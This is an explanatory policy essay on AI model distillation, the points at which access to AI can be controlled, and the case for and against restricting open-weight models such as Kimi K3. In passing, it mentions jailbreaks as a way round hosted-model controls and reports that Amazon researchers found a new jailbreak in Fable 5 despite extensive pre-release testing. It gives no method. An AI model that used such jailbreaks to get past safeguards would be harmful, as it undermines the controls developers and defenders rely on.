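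On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

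Accounts differ on how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. American companies can protect their lead by guarding their services more closely if distillation explains the progress, but if Chinese developers would have made most of it anyway, closer guarding will inconvenience customers and gain only a little time.

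The second account is more plausible as a general explanation. A distiller still needs chips, a strong model to start from and engineers who can train it, and models as large as Kimi K3 need a lot of all three. But distillation could explain much of the last few months of catching up, particularly in skills for which good training examples are scarce. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without, but only the developers can run it.

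### Four points of control

| Point of control | Who can exclude whom | How fast | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A government can refuse to let a supplier sell to a buyer or a country | Immediately for new shipments, but installed chips last for years | Smuggled chips, chips made elsewhere, rentals too small for the rules |
| Cloud account | A provider can cut off a tenant, on its own decision or on a government's order | Minutes, once it has identified the tenant | Shell companies, foreign providers, privately owned machines |
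| Hosted model | The developer can refuse a customer, a country or a type of request, or withdraw the model | Hours | Jailbreaks, false accounts, distillation, rival models with the same ability |
| Weights | The developer can decide not to publish; afterwards nobody can exclude those who have a copy | Only before publication | Every copy already downloaded |

Faster controls are mostly also more precise. A developer can block one type of request from one customer, while a government that controls chips can only limit the computing power of a whole company or country, whatever it is used for. But chip controls apply to more people, since they also restrict those who run downloaded models.

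Few people own enough hardware for the largest open models, so most users of Kimi K3 must rent machines or use a company that hosts it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore favours placing controls on firms that provide access to models, and opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A host can see requests, which an ordinary cloud provider usually cannot, and can refuse dangerous ones even though it did not train the model. If only some hosts do this, the users they turn away will go to the others. Rules on hosts also become less effective as developers fit the same abilities into models that run on a gaming graphics card.

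### The case for restriction

Developers can correct a mistake with a hosted model within days or weeks, but they cannot undo one with published weights. Testing before release routinely misses flaws. Anthropic, two governments and outside groups spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers still found a new jailbreak.

The open model GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks on Firefox, and its developer cannot switch it off. Restricting access to more capable models is meant to give defenders time to prepare in the months before open models catch up. For example, Anthropic and the government gave Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure first, so that the operators could repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool.

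An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Developers who publish a model's weights would have to do this before release, by testing the model, filtering its training data or keeping the most dangerous version private.

The weakness of the case is that a legal duty imposed by the United States does not bind Moonshot, which is based in China. Once a laboratory anywhere publishes a model with a given ability, restricting other laboratories provides very little protection.

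### The case for wide access

Customers of a hosted model can lose it without warning. On 12 June, a hospital in Madrid or a start-up in Lagos that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access because of an order from a government it had no say in. It could have carried on if it had been running a model from downloaded weights. According to another article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model of their own, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can instead adapt an open model to their own language and laws.

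Open models also help competition, because customers can compare prices from different companies hosting the same model. Researchers can examine and retrain the weights, and can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear. Security teams that are not on any government's approved list can use open models to look for flaws in their own software.

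Wide access also limits the power of whoever decides who can use a model. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly letting one political party use a new model before an election while refusing the other. Restrictions may also fail to achieve their own goals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad, and a second Lawfare article disputes the assumption that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

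Downloadable weights give users only partial independence. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on rented chips depends on a cloud provider instead of the model's developer. The supply of new open models also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, which could stop publishing them at any time.

Restriction is most useful for an ability that no published model has yet. Once one does, keeping similar models closed prevents little harm but still has all the drawbacks of restriction. For a new ability, a developer could host the model for a while and publish the weights later, giving up only some openness. A delay like Moonshot's 12 days would be long enough for further testing, but not for the operators of power grids and hospitals to repair their software.
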